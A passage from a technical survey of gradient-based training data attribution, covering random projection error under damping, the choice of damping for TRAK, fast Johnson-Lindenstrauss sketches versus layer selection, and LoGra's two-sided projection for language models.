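Training gradients lie in the range of F because F is built from them, but the gradient of a new query usually does not. It is the sum of a part inside the range and a part q⊥ that is orthogonal to every training gradient. Without projection, q⊥ adds nothing to any score, with or without damping, because F + λI does not mix the two parts. A random projection does mix them, because orthogonal vectors rarely stay exactly orthogonal after projection. Hu and colleagues call the resulting false influence "leakage".

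In the smallest example, F = diag(1, 0), the training gradient is (1, 0) and the query gradient is (0, 1), so the true score is 0. With P = (1, 1), the projected score is 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.99 at λ = 0.01. This equals the training example's self-influence, even though the two gradients are orthogonal.

For any λ above zero, Hu and colleagues bound the leakage by

ε‖g‖ ‖q⊥‖ (1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²),

where ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The bound requires k to be of the order of the rank of F divided by ε², so the effective dimension no longer helps. Extra queries raise k only logarithmically. The factor in brackets is large at realistic damping: with ‖F‖ = 1 and λ = 0.01 it is 20,100, and ε would have to be about 0.0000005 to hold the leakage to 1% of the product of the two lengths. That is too loose to guide the choice of k in practice. It does establish that leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k,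 and in the team's experiments it fell quickly.

Those experiments used logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. Each setting had 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, and every measurement was repeated with five random projections. The eigenvalues of F fell steeply in all three, so at moderate damping the effective dimension was far below the maximum rank of 5,000. The researchers measured the error as a fraction of undamped self-influence and plotted its 95th percentile against k/d(λ). The error began to fall once k was about as large as d(λ), as the theorem predicts, even though the test gradients could leak. This percentile excludes the worst 5% of pairs, which matter more when a search covers millions of examples.

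### Damping and the decline of TRAK

Park and colleagues supported their regularisation hypothesis with earlier work on regression with compressed features. The effective dimension, d(λ), makes the hypothesis more precise. The average self-influence of the training examples is exactly d(λ) at full length with damping λ, and k in an undamped sketch, so the two averages match when d(λ) = k. With eigenvalues of 1/j², d(λ) is 15 at λ = 0.01 and 147 at λ = 0.0001. Raising k from 15 to 147 in an undamped sketch therefore has roughly the same effect as cutting the damping a hundredfold. This comparison matches only the averages, so individual scores can still differ, but it explains how a larger k could make TRAK worse. If the best damping is neither very large nor very small, an undamped method will also work best at an intermediate k.

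Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested the connection by varying λ and k together. They ran TRAK on a small network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 with the WikiText-2 collection of encyclopedia text, and calculated each LDS from 50 retrained models. At k = 8,192, TRAK did badly when λ was low, but once they tuned λ, larger projections gave a better LDS. They conclude that the decline Park and colleagues saw came from leaving λ untuned.

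They attribute this to the projected curvature matrix getting closer to singular, meaning not invertible, as k grows. To see how fast this can happen, suppose n sketches each have k independent standard normal entries. The true curvature is then 1 in every direction, so the inverse should multiply every direction by 1. But the smallest eigenvalue of the sketches' average outer product is about (1 − √(k/n))². When k is a tenth of n, that is 0.47, and the inverse multiplies the flattest direction by about 2. When k is nine tenths of n, it is 0.0026, and the multiplier is about 380. Once k exceeds n, the matrix is singular and has no inverse without damping. With the 5,000 training examples that Hu and colleagues used, a k of 8,192 would be well past that point. Real gradients are less uniform than these sketches, but chance affects their smallest eigenvalues in the same way, and adding λ limits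 the multiplier.

Results from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, fit this account. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that adding λI to TRAK's matrix was necessary for a good LDS, and that the value of λ mattered a great deal at both k = 4,096 and k = 32,768. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) used a tuned λ and found that k still strongly affected TRAK's best result, so the researchers kept 32,768 dimensions. They stored the sketches at four bytes per number because two bytes made the scores much worse. Li and colleagues likewise advise language-model developers to use the largest projection their resources allow.

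Too much damping is also harmful. In *GUDA* (2026), a diffusion attribution method's top-1 agreement was 71.6% at λ = 0.01 but only 29.3% at λ = 0.1, while λ = 0.001 did about as well as 0.01. These values do not carry over to other software, because some programs add λ to a sum over training examples and others add it to an average. With 5,000 examples, a λ of 0.01 on the average equals 50 on the sum. Wang, Deng and colleagues also found that the best settings varied across datasets and models.

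### Choosing λ without retraining

Tuning λ by LDS requires retraining many models, which attribution methods are meant to avoid. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* tuned λ on the same LDS benchmark it used to report results, and gave the best score for each of the two methods it compared. This keeps the comparison fair but makes each score somewhat optimistic. For practical use, the paper suggests tuning λ on a smaller LDS benchmark or judging the retrieved images by eye.

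Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the finished model. They replace the rank correlation in the LDS with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size, which they can differentiate with respect to λ. Under some technical assumptions, and for most queries that resemble the training data, this correlation rises as λ increases from zero. They then derive a condition under which it is still rising, namely that a first quantity, which depends on retrained models, exceeds

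ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where tₘ = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵐFq.

Every quantity in ξ comes from the trained model. The inverse multiplies each direction of the query gradient by 1/(μ + λ), and ξ is a weighted average of these multipliers divided by their root mean square. ξ is 1 when all the multipliers are equal, as they nearly are under very heavy damping. If 99% of the weight has a multiplier of 1 and the remaining 1% has a multiplier of 100, ξ is 0.2. A low value means a few flat directions dominate the score.

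The quantity that depends on retraining also lies between 0 and 1 whenever it is positive, so Wang, Deng and colleagues replace it with 0.5. They compute ξ for a set of queries at several values of λ and choose the λ whose average ξ is closest to 0.5. The choice of 0.5 isn't derived from a theorem, but thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes sharply with λ in that region. For projected gradients, the sketches replace the full gradients in the formula.

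The tests of the rule covered six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music, with projections of 512 or 4,096 dimensions and one case without projection. The rule generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0 and was often close to the best value in the sweep. It also worked for TRAK, although it was derived for a slightly different score. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of F was less reliable, since no percentile worked consistently. The tests did not include a large language model or any measure of accuracy besides the LDS.

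### Accurate to the damped score, or to retraining

A sketch can closely reproduce the damped score and still predict the effects of retraining badly. The easiest way to reduce sketch error is to raise λ, because the inverse then varies less between directions and the projection has less to distort. But with a very large λ, the score is almost the inner product of the gradients divided by λ, and Park and colleagues' ablation had already shown that TRAK performs badly without the inverse.

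Hu and colleagues found the same conflict when they plotted both measures against λ. The sketch error was smallest under heavy damping, while the LDS usually peaked at an intermediate λ. They recommend first choosing the λ with the best LDS on a small validation set, using a generously large k, and then finding how large k must be for that λ. In their experiments, a k of 10 to 100 times d(λ) was enough to approach the best attainable LDS. For an effective dimension of 147, that is about 1,500 to 15,000 dimensions, so k must still be chosen within a wide range. Choosing λ by LDS also requires retraining, but the rule from Wang, Deng and colleagues could be used to choose it without retraining.

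Even a sketch with no error would inherit the damped score's errors. The theory lets a sketch discard directions with curvature far below λ because they barely affect the damped score, but they may still matter to what happens when a model is retrained. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do. Its method, ASTRA, uses no projection. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate of (F + λI)⁻¹q and corrects it iteratively, using curvature measured on batches of training data, and usually converges in fewer than 200 steps. ASTRA achieved a higher LDS than EK-FAC in most of the paper's tests. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaging ASTRA's scores over several models gave an LDS of about 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

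To find out where the improvement came from, they computed the LDS using only the part of the solution that lay along eigenvectors of EK-FAC's curvature matrix with eigenvalues above a threshold. They lowered the threshold tenfold at a time, from 0.1 to 0.00001. On MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, restricting the solution to high-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged in the steep directions, while it was still converging in the flat ones. Stopping such a solver early has a similar effect to using a small k. For the older solver without the EK-FAC starting point, stopping after J steps of size α adds roughly 1/(αJ) to the damping, so 1,000 steps of size 0.01 add about 0.1.

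The experiment covered two simple image datasets, and the researchers set λ to only 0.0001 so that flat directions could have a visible effect. It therefore does not show that very light damping is best in general. The evidence for computing the inverse accurately is broader. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared several curvature approximations against retraining and found that the more accurate ones generally gave better attributions, although the advantage shrank as training approached convergence.

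Hu and colleagues acknowledge the tension with ASTRA's result and leave open how projection error and damping error combine. If flat directions carry useful information, keeping it in a random sketch requires a small λ and therefore a large k. With eigenvalues of 1/j², lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the effective dimension tenfold and the storage per training example by about as much. ASTRA avoids this storage, but searching for influential examples then requires recomputing every candidate's full gradient.

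## Sketching every parameter or keeping only some layers

An analyst without enough compute to recompute full gradients can sketch the whole gradient or keep only the gradients of a few layers, as Pruthi and colleagues did with TracIn on ImageNet. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) argues that choosing layers distorts influence scores and that structured random projections make it unnecessary. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), however, found that gradients from a few well-chosen parts of a model identified training examples better than the full gradient did.

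### Where dense projection runs out of memory

Schioppa fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and projected the gradient of one layer at a time on a V100 GPU. The largest dense projection that fit in memory had 128 dimensions for an ordinary layer and 32 for the token embeddings, the large table of vectors that represent the vocabulary. Reaching 4,096 dimensions meant repeating the projection 32 times for an ordinary layer, which took 0.77 seconds per gradient, and 128 times for the embeddings, which took 4 seconds. Newer GPUs have more memory, but models have grown too. According to *Traceprop* (2026), a single projection matrix for all layers of a 1-billion-parameter model would take up tens of gigabytes, so its attribution method avoids using one.

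TRAK's GPU code avoids storing the projection matrix, but Schioppa found that its running time rose from 359 milliseconds per gradient at k = 4,096 to 15.5 seconds at k = 262,144.

### Random signs, a transform and a sample

The cheapest way to shorten a gradient is to keep k randomly chosen coordinates and multiply them by √(p/k). The resulting inner products are right on average, but if a gradient has most of its weight in a few entries, the sample will usually miss them. The fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, which Ailon and Chazelle introduced in the 2000s, first spreads the weight over all coordinates. In its simplest form it has three steps:

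1. Flip the sign of each coordinate at random, using the same signs for every gradient.
2. Multiply by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1/√p or −1/√p. Its rows are at right angles to one another, so this step preserves every length and inner product exactly.
3. Keep k coordinates and multiply them by √(p/k).

With p = 4, the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 2, 2) or (−2, −2, −2, −2) after the first two steps. Any two coordinates, multiplied by √2, then have a squared length of 16, the same as the original vector. Without the transform, two sampled coordinates scaled the same way would have a squared length of 32 or 0.

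The random signs protect against the reverse problem, where the Hadamard matrix turns an evenly spread vector into a spike. For example, it turns (2, 2, 2, 2) into (4, 0, 0, 0). Flipping one sign first gives (2, 2, −2, 2), which the matrix turns into (2, −2, 2, 2). In four dimensions, half of the sign patterns still produce a spike, but for long vectors a spike is extremely unlikely. For a gradient of length 1 with p = 124 million entries, a standard probability bound called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of any transformed entry exceeding 7/√p is below 1%.

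The transform is fast because a program never has to build the Hadamard matrix. It replaces pairs of numbers with their sum and difference, then repeats this with different pairings for log₂ p rounds. An 8-billion-parameter gradient, padded with zeros to 2³³ entries, needs 33 rounds and about 283 billion additions and subtractions, compared with about 95 trillion for the dense projection to 11,800 dimensions. The number of operations in the transform also doesn't depend on k, so a longer sketch takes hardly any more time to compute. A Fourier transform can replace the Hadamard matrix because it also spreads out spikes.

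### Adapting the transform to GPUs and TPUs

Ailon and Chazelle's original version, which Schioppa calls FJL, ends with a sparse Gaussian matrix instead of a plain sample. Its few non-zero entries are at random positions, so the program must fetch numbers from all over memory, which GPUs and TPUs (Google's machine learning chips) do inefficiently. On a TPU, FJL took 9 seconds per GPT-2 gradient.

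Schioppa's solution uses the fact that a large Hadamard matrix is a Kronecker product of small ones. A vector of about a million entries can be arranged as a 1,024-by-1,024 table, and the program can transform the columns and then the rows. Shuffling the rows or columns of the two small matrices supplies randomness while tracking only 2,048 positions instead of a million. Schioppa built three methods from this idea:

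- **AFJL** applies random signs and a shuffled Hadamard transform, multiplies each coordinate by its own Gaussian number, and keeps the first k.
- **AFFD** adds a second shuffled Hadamard transform before keeping the first k coordinates.
- **QK** replaces the whole sequence with a Kronecker product of small random orthogonal matrices, keeping only some rows of each.

Schioppa proved that AFFD and QK approximately preserve lengths with high probability. For AFFD, the required k is proportional to (log p)²/ε², ignoring smaller terms, so k depends slightly on the size of the model, which it doesn't for a dense projection. The guarantee for QK is weaker and worsens as the number of small matrices grows.

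Another of Schioppa's theorems rules out a general guarantee for the Fastfood transform, which earlier researchers had used to save memory. Fastfood was designed to turn short vectors into long ones, so compressing a gradient means running it in reverse. The reversed version cuts the gradient into blocks of length k, applies a Hadamard transform to each, multiplies the results by Gaussian numbers, and eventually adds the blocks together. Because no random signs are applied before the first transform, a gradient can lie in a single block and have a pattern that the transform concentrates into a single entry. A single Gaussian number then scales the whole gradient. About 38% of the time, that number lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the sketch loses more than three quarters of the gradient's squared length, however large k is.

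Fastfood still worked well on GPT-2, and Schioppa suggests that real gradients may never have the patterns that make it fail. The table shows how large k had to be for sketched inner products to reach a given correlation with the exact ones, and the time and memory used per gradient.

| Method | k for correlation above 0.95 | k for correlation above 0.99 | GPU time | TPU time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
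| FJL | 1,024 | 8,192 | 123 ms | 8,997 ms | 6.9 GB |
| Fastfood | 1,024 | 16,384 | 197 ms | 8,694 ms | 4.1 GB |
| AFFD | 1,024 | 8,192 | 205 ms | 134 ms | 3.2 GB |
| AFJL | 4,096 | 32,768 | 116 ms | 89 ms | 2.9 GB |
| QK | 16,384 | 131,072 | 82 ms | 64 ms | 1.7 GB |

QK is the fastest but needs 16 times as much storage as AFFD for the same accuracy. AFFD is the better choice for an index of millions of examples, because a program computes each sketch once but reads it for every query. Using a Fourier transform cut AFFD's GPU time to 104 milliseconds.

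### The 2024 case against choosing layers

Schioppa tested layer selection on 4,096 pairs of examples by correlating the inner product of their full gradients with the inner product of their gradients from a single layer. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.90 for the third layer, 0.75 for the first, 0.38 for the sixth and 0.16 for the token embeddings. The AFJL sketch reached 0.98 with 8,192 numbers per example, whereas a single GPT-2 layer has about 7 million parameters. Results were similar for BART on a question-answering dataset, where the best layer reached 0.91 and the worst 0.41.

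This test compares the sketch with a plain inner product of full gradients, without an inverse curvature matrix. Schioppa chose this reference because an LDS evaluation would have required at least 50 fine-tuned models and more settings to tune. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that the sketch closely tracks the full-gradient score, but the test doesn't measure whether that score predicts the effects of retraining.

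Schioppa also estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian from single layers of GPT-2 and found errors of 19% to 72%, even after rescaling the estimates to fit as well as possible. AFFD kept the error below 5% with 1,024 dimensions. But the largest eigenvalues correspond to the directions of highest curvature, while the inverse Hessian in an influence score gives the most weight to the directions of lowest curvature. Accurate top eigenvalues are therefore weak evidence that the inverse is accurate.

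Sketching also made it possible to study the Hessians of larger models. The usual method repeatedly multiplies vectors by the Hessian and stores every result. For GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters, 1,000 of these vectors would take 3 TB, but sketching them down to about a million dimensions each reduces that to 4 GB. Studies of small networks had suggested that a classifier with three classes would have two unusually large eigenvalues, and that its gradient would mostly point along the corresponding eigenvectors. Schioppa found six unusually large eigenvalues for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on a three-class task, and the alignment was only 27%. The alignment was 35% for GPT-2 Large and 8% for BART. Negative eigenvalues, which had faded during training in the small networks, stayed relatively large in RoBERTa.

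Schioppa also measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions in which fine-tuning still reaches 90% of the full model's performance. The search starts with few directions and doubles the number whenever 2,000 training steps bring too little improvement. RoBERTa needed about 8,192 directions for the three-class task. To summarise news articles, BART needed between 17 and 34 million by one measure of quality and all of its roughly 130 million parameters by a stricter one. The small intrinsic dimensions found in classifiers therefore don't carry over to models that generate text. This doesn't mean that attribution needs a k of 17 million, because training a model inside a random subspace is much harder than comparing two gradients.

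### The 2026 case for choosing components

Hinterleitner and colleagues tested whether gradients could recover a known training example. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open language model, and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair to create a query. For each query, they used BM25 keyword search to pick five candidates, always including the original pair, and counted a success if the original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity with the query's. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

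In a harder version, OLMo itself generated a new response to each paraphrased prompt. The correct match was still the original training pair, even if the new response had little in common with it.

The model's 113 components are the embedding table and seven weight matrices in each of its 16 layers. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the inner products of their components, so Hinterleitner and colleagues computed the component inner products once and could then score any combination of components without using the gradients again. Starting with none, they added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised retrieval accuracy the most, until they had added them all. The projections they compared against used random signs and had 1% or 5% as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Hinterleitner's 2025 master's thesis, *Select or Project?*, reports the accuracies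 for these projections.

| | Paraphrased answers | Answers written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 |
| Random projection, 1% and 5% | about 0.994 | about 0.20 |
| Best greedy selection | 0.998 | about 0.36 |

The methods differ little in the first column. With 988 queries, a score of 0.993 means seven errors and 0.998 means two. In at least four of the seven, GPT-4o-mini had followed an instruction it was supposed to paraphrase, for example by translating a German passage.

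The gap in the second column is much larger, but Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the components using the same queries they scored them on. The full search compares 6,441 combinations, and the best of so many will look better than it is. With 988 queries, chance should lift the best of 113 equally good components by only three or four percentage points, and some single components reached about 0.33. So part of the advantage is probably real, but measuring it requires new queries.

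The comparison of running times also favours selection more than it should. Selection took about 4 hours and the two projections took over 900, or an estimated 300 if the team had been able to store and reuse the projected gradients. But the team used TRAK's dense projector, whose running time grows with k, and their smaller projection had 11.8 million dimensions, over 1,000 times as many as Schioppa needed for a correlation of 0.99 with AFFD. A fast transform would have avoided most of that time. The selected gradients also take far more storage than a small sketch. Five per cent of this model is 59 million numbers, or 235 MB per example at four bytes each, so a million examples would fill 235 TB. An AFFD sketch with 8,192 dimensions takes 33 KB per example.

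### Whether the two results conflict

Both results can be true, because Schioppa measured closeness to the full-gradient score, while Hinterleitner and colleagues measured success at a task. Suppose a model has two components. In the first, the query's gradient has an inner product of 0.5 with the original example's gradient and 0.3 with a distractor's. In the second, the values are 1.0 and 1.4. The full-gradient scores are therefore 1.5 for the original and 1.7 for the distractor. The distractor ranks higher under the full gradient or a perfect sketch of it, but the original ranks higher if only the first component is used.

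Hinterleitner and colleagues saw this difference in their data. The projections' scores agreed almost perfectly with those of the full gradient on paraphrases, at about 0.999. On the model's own answers, a selection built to imitate the full gradient needed about 55% of the parameters to match the projections. Yet the projections, like the full gradient, retrieved little better than chance. Among single components, the attention value matrices agreed with the full gradient more closely than the query matrices did (0.615 on average, against 0.298) but were less accurate (0.198 against 0.255).

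A method that retrieves the original may not be finding what influenced the model. A paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original, so failure on paraphrases would be a serious fault. But a new answer from OLMo may depend mostly on other training data, and then a method that ranks the original first is wrong about influence. Keyword search beat TRAK at finding matching text but not at finding the text that influenced the model, so selecting components by how well they retrieve originals could make a gradient method behave more like keyword search.

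Evidence from retraining is mixed. TRAK's LDS fell sharply when it used only last-layer features. This supports using the whole gradient, though the last layer is only one possible choice of which layers to keep. *LESSER* (2026) found that output-layer gradients and a method using more of the model selected largely different training examples, but that the two selections pushed the model in similar directions.

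Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared how useful different layers are for cleaning data. They added wrong labels to eight language datasets, fine-tuned four models, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and trained again. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst. Early and middle attention layers often did best, contrary to earlier advice to use the embeddings. The ranking depended on the model and the attribution method, and for Llama 3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

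The method of combining scores also mattered. In one alternative to averaging, each validation example and layer votes for the training examples with the lowest influence. On Mistral, switching from averaging to voting moved one method's final-classification-layer scores from 12th place to joint first. Some layers may therefore look uninformative only because a few extreme scores dominate the average.

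### An experiment to separate them

A direct test needs a model small enough to retrain many times, such as GPT-2. Researchers would train it on 50 to 100 random halves of a dataset, choose components using one set of queries, and compute the LDS on another. They would compare the full gradient, a fast sketch of it, the selected components, a sketch of those components with the same k, and a random set of components of equal size. If the selected components predicted the results of retraining better than the full gradient did, the discarded layers would be adding noise. If they did better only at retrieval, the retrieval scores would reflect similarity between texts.

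Every version should also include an inverse curvature matrix with its own tuned λ. Neither Schioppa's attribution test nor the retrieval benchmark used one. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share, so it might remove the same noise as component selection. If it does, the advantage of selection would shrink or disappear.

Existing LDS results do not settle even the narrower question of how well fast transforms work. GRASS (Hu and colleagues) reports that a fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform matched a dense Gaussian projection on MNIST, with both reaching an LDS of about 0.435 at k = 8,192. Hu and colleagues identify the fast transform as the projector in TRAK's software, but Schioppa describes that projector as dense. Its running time on a ResNet-9 also rose from 32 to 82 seconds as k went from 2,048 to 8,192, whereas a Hadamard transform should take almost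 the same time at both sizes. The comparison may therefore be between two dense projections. Software for large models has so far mostly used other methods. The attribution library *dattri-LLM* (2026) lists dense and sparse matrices and coordinate samples as its random maps, but no Hadamard transform.

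## Projecting inputs and errors separately with LoGra

The projections described so far all start from a gradient that has already been computed. Most of its entries belong to linear layers, where the gradient is a sum of products of much shorter vectors, so a program can project these vectors to fewer dimensions before multiplying them. Garima and colleagues described this two-sided projection in an appendix to the TracIn paper, and two later methods, LoGra and TrackStar, use it on language models with billions of parameters.

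### The gradient as a sum of outer products

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to produce the output y = Wx. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, passes this layer the gradient of the loss with respect to y. This vector, e, is the error at the layer's output. The weight in row i and column j of W affects only output i, in proportion to input j, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is eᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product exᵀ, which contains every entry of e multiplied by every entry of x.

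A language model applies the same weights to every token, so the tokens' contributions add up:

G = Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each token supplies only 8,192 numbers, while G has 16.8 million entries.

For a single token, the inner product of two gradients is (e·e′)(x·x′), so an analyst could store x and e instead of their product. This suits an image classifier's last layer, which has one input vector per image. But the vectors of a 1,000-token text contain 8.2 million numbers, half as many as G, and comparing two such texts means summing over a million pairs of tokens. Garima and colleagues also note that separately stored vectors don't seem to suit fast nearest-neighbour search, which needs one vector per example.

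### Two small matrices in place of a large one

Two-sided projection uses two independent random matrices. R has k₁ rows and shortens the inputs, and S has k₂ rows and shortens the output errors. The program multiplies the shortened vectors and adds up the results:

Σₜ (Seₜ)(Rxₜ)ᵀ = S(Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ)Rᵀ = SGRᵀ.

The result is a k₂-by-k₁ matrix, which the program stores as a vector of k = k₁k₂ numbers. This matrix equals the full gradient G projected from both sides, although the program never forms G.

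This is the same as multiplying the flattened gradient by one large matrix P. Each stored number is a weighted sum of all entries of G, and the weight on the entry in row i and column j is an entry from column i of S times an entry from column j of R. P therefore contains every product of an entry of R and an entry of S, so it is their Kronecker product.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with R = (1, −1) and S = (1, 1). The first token has x = (3, 1) and e = (2, 0), so Rx = 2, Se = 2 and their product is 4. The second has x = (1, 2) and e = (−1, 3), so Rx = −1, Se = 2 and their product is −2. The sketch is the sum of these products, 4 − 2 = 2. Projecting the full gradient gives the same result. Summed over both tokens, the gradient has rows (5, 0) and (3, 6), and the large projection has weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, which gives 5 − 0 + 3 − 6 = 2.

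The saving is much larger in a real layer. The table compares the two approaches for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer projected to 64 by 64, or 4,096 numbers.

| | Two small matrices | One dense matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 524,288 | 68.7 billion |
| Memory at two bytes per entry | 1 MB | 137 GB |
| Multiplications for a 1,000-token text | 0.5 billion | 86 billion |

About 17 billion of the 86 billion multiplications go into forming the full gradient, and the rest into projecting it.

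### From TracIn's appendix to LoGra

Garima and colleagues showed that the two-sided sketch gives the right inner product on average. Because R and S are independent, the average of (Se·Se′)(Rx·Rx′) is the product of the separate averages, (e·e′)(x·x′). Their ImageNet experiment used the outer-product structure to compress the last layer's gradient. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (Choenni, Shutova and Garrette, 2023) used TracIn with random-projection sketches of 10,000 training examples per task to measure how much a multilingual model's predictions in one language depended on training data in another.

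In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to credit or pay the people whose writing trains language models, which requires scoring a very large training set for many outputs. Their method, LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), uses a two-sided projection that Chang and colleagues describe as equivalent to TracIn's. LoGra adds an inverse curvature matrix and a simple way to compute the sketches during ordinary backpropagation.

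LoGra attaches a small side path to each layer, so that the output becomes

y = Wx + SᵀCRx,

where C is a k₂-by-k₁ matrix of zeros. The side path contributes nothing to the output, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the gradient of the loss with respect to C is Σₜ (Seₜ)(Rxₜ)ᵀ, which is the two-sided sketch. Standard software computes this gradient automatically. The side path resembles a LoRA adapter with an extra matrix in the middle.

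An analyst runs every training example through the model once, saves the example's sketch for each layer, and averages the sketches' outer products to get a projected curvature matrix for each layer. If each sketch has 4,096 numbers, this matrix has 16.8 million entries and is small enough to invert directly, so LoGra doesn't need the K-FAC approximation. Choe and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. For each query, the analyst multiplies the query's sketch by the inverse and takes inner products with the stored sketches.

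R and S can be random or come from principal component analysis (PCA). With PCA, the rows of R are the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrix for the inputs, and the rows of S are the leading eigenvectors of its matrix for the output errors. Choe and colleagues reason that damping already shrinks the contribution of flat directions, so a projection can drop them.

However, PCA on each side doesn't select the steepest directions of the whole layer. Under K-FAC, each direction pairs an input eigenvector with an error eigenvector, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues on both sides are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping the top 64 per side retains the pair (64, 64), with a curvature of 1/4,096, but discards the pair (65, 1), whose curvature of 1/65 is about 63 times larger. Even dropping only the flattest directions may be harmful, given the evidence from ASTRA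 that flat directions help predict the effects of retraining.

### Accuracy on small models, speed on large ones

Choe and colleagues measured accuracy on three models small enough to retrain: a simple network on FashionMNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText. They computed the LDS from 100 random halves of each dataset, training between 5 and 20 models on each half. They also removed the highest-ranked examples for each query, retrained, and checked whether the model now misclassified the image or predicted the text less well.

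LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than TRAK, plain gradient inner products and similarity between internal representations. Each method could use only one trained model, which is realistic for language models but puts TRAK at a disadvantage because it gains so much from averaging over models. The GPT-2 test did not include TRAK because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

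PCA beat random matrices on the two image datasets but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect this was because their version of K-FAC didn't account for a transformer reusing its weights for every token. They therefore chose random matrices for the larger language models.

The large-scale experiments used GPT-2 XL, Pythia-1.4B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The table shows the speeds for Llama3-8B-Instruct on one 80 GB A100 GPU. A pair is one training example scored against one query.

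| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| First pass over the data, tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 4,696 |
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Scoring, 4 queries at a time, pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Scoring, 256 queries at a time, pairs per second | not run | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 14–15 GB |

EK-FAC needs a second pass for its eigenvalue correction, and its scoring is slow because it recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. TRAK ran out of memory on models of this size.

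Choe and colleagues report that LoGra is up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC, but this compares LoGra processing 256 queries at a time with EK-FAC processing four. With four queries each, LoGra is about 130 times faster. The larger batch is a real advantage, since full gradients leave EK-FAC little memory for more queries, but the 6,500 figure also excludes the first pass. For 256 queries and a billion tokens, Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC needs 11,300 GPU hours. At the speeds in the table, LoGra needs about 59 hours for the first pass and less than two for scoring, so it is nearly 200 times faster for the first batch of queries, and its advantage grows with each later batch.

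The evidence for accuracy at this scale is much weaker. Choe and colleagues had no retrained models to compare against, so they judged the results by reading them. Some matches looked convincing, such as a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams for an answer about a dream-manipulation product. Others did not, such as the news report about a criminal sentencing that ranked first for Pythia-1.4B's list of the pros and cons of household robots.

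Choe and colleagues suggest that an incoherent answer may have an uninformative gradient, that the sample may have contained nothing relevant, or that the gradients may reflect features people can't recognise. They did not test these explanations. They also assume that Llama 3 trained on most of these web pages, but this is uncertain, and a passage that wasn't in the training data can't have influenced the model.

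The accuracy tests also used larger sketches, with 128 dimensions per side compared with 64 for the large models.

### The price of projecting each side separately

Hu and colleagues extended their theory of damped projections to the two-sided case. They assume that a layer's curvature matrix has K-FAC's form, F = A ⊗ E, with A for the inputs and E for the output errors. Without damping, k₁ must be at least the rank of A, and k₂ at least the rank of E. With damping λ, both of these conditions must hold, up to a constant factor:

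k₁ ≥ (d(λ/‖E‖) + log(1/δ)) / ε², with the effective dimension d computed from A

k₂ ≥ (d(λ/‖A‖) + log(1/δ)) / ε², with d computed from E.

Here ‖A‖ and ‖E‖ are the largest eigenvalues of A and E. The damping is rescaled because each curvature in F is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of E. An input direction can be ignored only if its curvature is well below λ even when paired with the error direction that has the largest eigenvalue, so its own eigenvalue must be well below λ/‖E‖.

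If both conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the scores of all gradients in the range of F have the same error limit as in the one-sided guarantee. But the total dimension, k₁k₂, grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². If both effective dimensions are 10, and we ignore the constant and the logarithm, an ε of 0.5 requires 40 dimensions per side, or 1,600 in total, and an ε of 0.25 requires 160 per side, or 25,600. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much storage, compared with four times for a dense projection.

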